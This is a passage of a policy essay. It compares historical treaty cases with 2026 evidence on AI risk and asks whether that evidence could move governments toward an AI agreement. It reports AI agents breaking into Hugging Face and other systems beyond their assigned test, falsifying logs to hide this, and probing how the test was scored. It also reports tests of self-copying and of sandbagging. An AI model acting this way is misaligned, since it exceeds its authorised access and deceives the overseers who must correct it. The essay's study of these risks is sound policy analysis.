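|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985–90 | p | Substitutes, American trade threats, the risk of domestic rules | Costs and vulnerability for most states, expert networks for the early American position |
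| Fallout, 1963 | D | The missile crisis, easy detection, the option of testing underground | Costs and vulnerability |
| Underground tests, 1958–99 | r | The value of testing, Soviet fear of spying, Senate politics | Expert networks for Eisenhower's retreat, costs for the long stalemate |
| Sulphur, 1979–85 | D | The Green Party, industry's wish for equal rules abroad | Costs and vulnerability, if vulnerability means what officials believed |
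| Arctic pollutants, 2001 | D, mainly for Arctic states | Rich countries' existing bans | Costs and vulnerability |
| Nuclear winter, 1983–87 | D, and r for modest cuts | Soviet reform, Pershing missiles, Western protest | Costs for the refusal of deep cuts, neither for the INF Treaty |
| Missile defence, 1967–72 | C | Congress, the bargain over offensive weapons | Expert networks |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | C | Nixon's wish for credit, anger over chemical weapons | Expert networks |
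| Whaling, 1982 to the present | p, at first left uncertain | New members without whalers, moral objections | Costs for the 1982 vote, neither for keeping the ban on minkes |
| Climate, 1990 to the present | p | Free riding, industry campaigns, party politics | Costs, though neither predicts the American reversals |

Costs and vulnerability predict more of these outcomes than expert networks do. The count is weak evidence about treaties in general, because the cases illustrate different ways evidence can work and are not a random sample. Some of the judgments are also close, such as the one on ozone, which depends on how much weight is given to DuPont's CFC substitutes.

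Expert networks had the most influence on missile defence and biological weapons, where the evidence changed the estimated cost of giving up the weapons. A government can estimate the price of a scrubber from an engineer's quotation, but in 1969 nobody had fought a nuclear war or a large biological war, so governments had to rely on expert judgement of what those weapons were worth. This agrees with Zito's finding that experts matter most while costs are unknown. When the costs are familiar and fall on an industry that can argue its own case, as with coal and oil, experts on the damage have much less room to change a government's position.

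### What would separate the theories

The two theories are compatible if experts estimate the damage and the costs, and governments then act on the estimates. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that scientific understanding can shape what states want, and Haas accepts that power and politics limit what experts achieve. They still disagree about whether it matters which experts a government hears. The network is a cause in its own right only if another competent group would have given substantially different estimates; otherwise it just passes on information.

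The United States and the Soviet Union received opposite expert advice about germ weapons and each followed it, which is some evidence that such advice matters. But Soviet leaders also expected to keep their programme secret, so advice was not the only difference.

West Germany and Britain received the same findings about sulphur. West Germany was alarmed about its own forests, and scientists had won over one of its ministries. Neither was true of Britain, so either theory can explain why the two countries responded differently.

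Testing Haas's explanation, based on expert networks, against Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's, based on costs and vulnerability, requires two states with similar damage and costs but different access to experts. Britain and France partly fit. Both had a large CFC maker and resisted strong controls in 1987, but Britain also had a national group of ozone scientists that published reports in 1987 and 1988. If government records showed that Britain changed its position first, while both countries' manufacturers were equally far from selling substitutes, that would support Haas. If each government moved only when its own manufacturer was ready to sell substitutes, whatever its scientists had told it, that would support Sprinz and Vaahtoranta.

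## Whether evidence about AI could work the same way

No treaty yet limits how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system may become. The main argument for one is that companies may soon build systems that people cannot control, and that the harm would cross borders. By early December 2026 governments had evidence about this danger from scientific assessments, tests of what AI systems can do, and real incidents. The United States and China had agreed to discuss the danger and to warn each other of serious accidents, but neither had agreed to slow down.

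### Assessments and tests

The nearest equivalent to the IPCC's climate assessments is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United Nations also has a panel of scientists from all five of its regions, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July, chiefly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Bengio also introduced this report, in a joint message with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two assessments are not fully independent of each other.

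The British government has tested AI models since 2023 through what is now the AI Security Institute. One set of tests measures whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, which it might need to do to escape human control. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on these tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, though nobody had seen a model try to copy itself unprompted.

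The institute also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. It first found that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That is a change from almost threefold growth a year to more than fivefold. Like tests for strontium in children's teeth, these results measure something that could lead to harm, and scientists disagree about how much harm would follow.

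### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

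METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the American broadcaster VOA reports that they tried to hide it by falsifying logs. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

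More cases soon became public. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. According to Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC, the financial regulator.

The break-in is strong evidence that agents can work together against a target nobody gave them, but weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because the agents were pursuing a narrow goal and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. The closest historical parallel is the Bravo bomb test of 1954, whose effects exceeded its designers' expectations and reached outsiders. Governments did not sign a treaty until more than nine years after Bravo.

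### What governments did next

In June, before the break-in, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The two sides had not made clear which incidents would count or what they would tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

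Days later, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a safety accord. Görgen objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US government tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

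VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi calls on both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. He also told a reporter that he would accept "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026).

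Negotiators in Geneva failed to agree on rules for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted governments to begin negotiating binding limits in 2026, and seven countries proposed doing so. Governments agreed only to keep developing a possible accord until 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States. The talks are held under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

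Britain went furthest. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham published a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute. The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for it: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for the public good. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reported that several European Union ministers also called for a global agreement the next day.

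### Whether the evidence changed anyone's position

Burnham's case looks like a finding followed by a change of policy, but the letter cannot explain why he wanted a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 22 September, two months before the letter, that he planned to use the presidency to broker one. The letter may explain his new urgency and the cabinet committee on AI that he announced at the same time. So might the cyberattack that had disrupted Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, which Burnham believed AI tools had enabled.

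The American position on competition did not change between June and November. Bessent still said that the United States must stay ahead, and he called American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the break-in had an effect, the incident channel is the most likely one. It came two months later, and Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. But other factors could also explain the channel. Leaders want agreements to announce at summits, and by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, were publicly warning about the risks.

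The events of 2026 did even less to bring about the understanding on military decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi appear to have extended that agreement to other major military actions.

All of this evidence comes from speeches, interviews and press releases. Private records helped to explain the ABM Treaty and the American renunciation of germ weapons, but comparable records on AI will not be available for years, so any account of what moved these governments is provisional.

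### Probability and damage

For AI, estimates of p, the probability that the harm is real, are personal judgements. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic has put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 per cent. The analysts ABC interviewed disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe is.

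States have acted on disputed probabilities before. The United States supported the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, because the cuts cost so little. The balance of cost and damage is less favourable for AI. Suppose that slowing development would cost the United States $2 trillion and avert half the damage. If the probability of harm, p, is 0.1, joining is worthwhile only if the damage, D, exceeds $40 trillion, which is more than the American economy produces in a year. Human extinction would far exceed that threshold, but the damage from a break-in at a software company would be far below it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which harm to use in the calculation.

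Forecasts of ozone loss also had a firmer basis, because they relied on chemical reactions that anyone could study in a laboratory. Warnings about AI depend on whether AI systems will soon be able to design better successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The British institute's directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating their own research. No established theory predicts what would follow, so the assumption of recursive self-improvement resembles the 1983 guess about how much fuel burning suburbs would supply.

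Small losses of control over AI are already happening, and investigators can study them, whereas nobody could observe a small nuclear winter. Governments can learn something from each AI incident about how agents behave and how quickly companies notice, but much less about far more capable systems.

The damage, D, would probably cross borders, as fallout and PCBs did. An American company's agent entered an Australian health portal, and no one in Australia had a say in how the company tested it. Analysts told ABC News that an out-of-control AI would threaten both China and the United States, which would give the two rivals a common interest that West Germany and Britain never had over sulphur.

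But governments disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that this disagreement is at the centre of the UN's discussions and is sharpest between richer and poorer countries. American officials also tend to see the danger as coming from China. In his November interview, Bessent said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". The break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample, because an American company's agents carried it out.

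His mistake matters because a government that expects the harm to come from its rival will want stronger AI of its own. The same evidence can then raise both sides of the joining condition, by increasing both the expected damage and the value of a lead. The Pentagon argued similarly about nuclear winter, saying that the prospect of a worse war made missile defence more necessary.

### Whether anyone could check an agreement

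Free riding should be a smaller problem for AI than for climate change, because so few states lead the field. Trump has suggested that only China comes close to the United States. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two countries could avert 0.6 of the damage if both slowed down, but only 0.1 if one did, because the other would build the dangerous system anyway. If one country slows down, the other's participation then adds 0.5 to r, the share of the damage averted, compared with 0.1 in the first section's example of free riding. Each side would also need to check on the other, because if either cheated, r would fall from 0.6 to 0.1.

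Seismic instruments in other countries can detect an underground nuclear test. Training an AI model sends out no comparable signal, although the largest data centres are easy to see and use enormous amounts of electricity. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker compares the two problems and concludes that, for AI development that depends on thousands of specialised chips, enough preparation could reduce the difficulties of verification to a level that nuclear treaties have managed. States would first need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a basic verification system in place before a crisis that they could quickly expand.

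Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the wider comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments could not enforce limits on the spread of AI, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They would rather make societies better able to withstand misuse and accidents. Their objection is stronger against a permanent ban on a level of capability, which many companies will eventually be able to reach, than against a temporary limit on the largest projects of two countries.

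The military understanding would be even harder to verify. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have not decided which operations count as major. No instrument outside a command post could show whether an officer had considered a target or had simply approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

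Even the incident channel depends on information that governments may not have. Triolo says both countries would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The White House accord created no such requirement.

### Evidence in the developers' hands

Any country could measure ozone with its own spectrophotometer, but OpenAI held most of the record of what the agents did in July. Governments had similarly depended on data from CFC makers and whaling states. Britain is trying to reduce this dependence by testing models at its own institute. The American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

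Unlike Exxon, some AI companies publicise evidence of danger. The July letter asks the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Anthropic endorsed it and cited its own research on self-improvement, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Warnings that go against a company's commercial interest deserve extra weight, but Anthropic has given up little so far by endorsing this one, because the letter asks for the ability to slow down later and doesn't require any company to stop now. Leading companies could also gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

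AI testing has a further problem with no close parallel in the earlier cases. The British institute found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform on tests when prompted to (sandbagging). It had found no evidence of models doing so spontaneously, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A state could try to hide a nuclear test from seismometers by muffling the bomb in a cavern, but the presence of a seismometer did not change how the rock behaved.

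If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, governments can be confident that it has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have drawn it out. Tests can therefore support a case for restraint more easily than they can show that restraint is unnecessary, and a government that wants reassurance before it relaxes a limit may never get it. The whaling moratorium shows how long a limit can last in that situation.

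### The value of being ahead

AI differs most from the chemicals restricted by successful environmental treaties in C, the cost of restraint. DuPont was already developing substitutes for CFCs, and rich countries had already restricted most of the chemicals in the Stockholm Convention. No substitute offers the expected benefits of the most capable AI without the risks. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, but he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

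Evidence could still lower C, as it did for missile defence and germ weapons. An AI system that its owner cannot control is a poor weapon and a poor product, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not serving any purpose of OpenAI's. If experts in both countries came to believe the next generation of systems would behave the same way, each government would lose less by holding back.

Matthijs Maas makes part of this argument in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). He uses the nuclear record to argue that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. He also argues that many military uses of AI will remain prone to accidents, which makes promises of human control largely inadequate. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the physicists of the 1960s were judging a system that would probably fail at its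 main task, whereas AI systems succeed at a growing number of tasks. Evidence of their danger therefore usually arrives together with evidence of their usefulness.

The military understanding fits this account. Commanders already want to keep control of their own weapons, so states give up little by promising to do so. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

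### Acting before the evidence is clear

According to the UN panel, governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The British institute's letter says the signs of AI self-improvement may likewise become available only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. Andrea Miotti campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments to prohibit it now rather than wait "for another warning shot".

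One objection is that early action may rest on a mistake. The forecast for Germany's forests and the warning that nuclear winter could cause human extinction both overstated the harm. The sulphur cuts were worth making anyway, but halting AI development could delay medicines and other large benefits. A government that halted alone would also give up its lead.

In an invented example, a pause costs 100 and averts damage of 400 if the danger is real. By the joining condition, a pause is worthwhile if p, the probability that the danger is real, is above 0.25. A government can pause now, or it can spend 2 on inspectors, tests and agreements that would make a pause possible, and pause only if clear evidence arrives in time. The table gives the expected gain from each option.

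| Chance that the danger is real | Pause now | Prepare, with a 50% chance of clear evidence in time | Prepare, with a 10% chance of clear evidence in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −60 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 43 | 7 |

Preparing is worthwhile in every case shown because it costs little. Whether a government should also pause now depends on the probability of the danger and the chance of a timely warning. If the probability of the danger is 30 per cent, pausing now is better only if the chance of a timely warning is below about 24 per cent. People who disagree about pausing may therefore agree about the danger and differ about the chance of a timely warning. The figures assume that the evidence, when it comes, is correct and that a late pause works as well as an early one. Both assumptions favour waiting.

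Fist and colleagues offer the US government 23 "low-regret" recommendations, meaning steps that would be worth taking even if the danger proved smaller than they fear. West Germany's expert council applied the same test to sulphur emissions in 1983. The dialogue and the incident channel would also pass it if the two governments shared useful information through them.

Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and colleagues apply a similar idea to treaties in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). They propose the two-layer design of the ozone treaties, so that states could join a convention early and accept stricter duties in later protocols. The first ozone protocol came two and a half years after the convention, but the climate convention still has no protocol strict enough to meet its goals. If AI capabilities keep doubling in months, even two years may be too long. Burnham has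 said that the world cannot wait for the G20 summit of November 2027.
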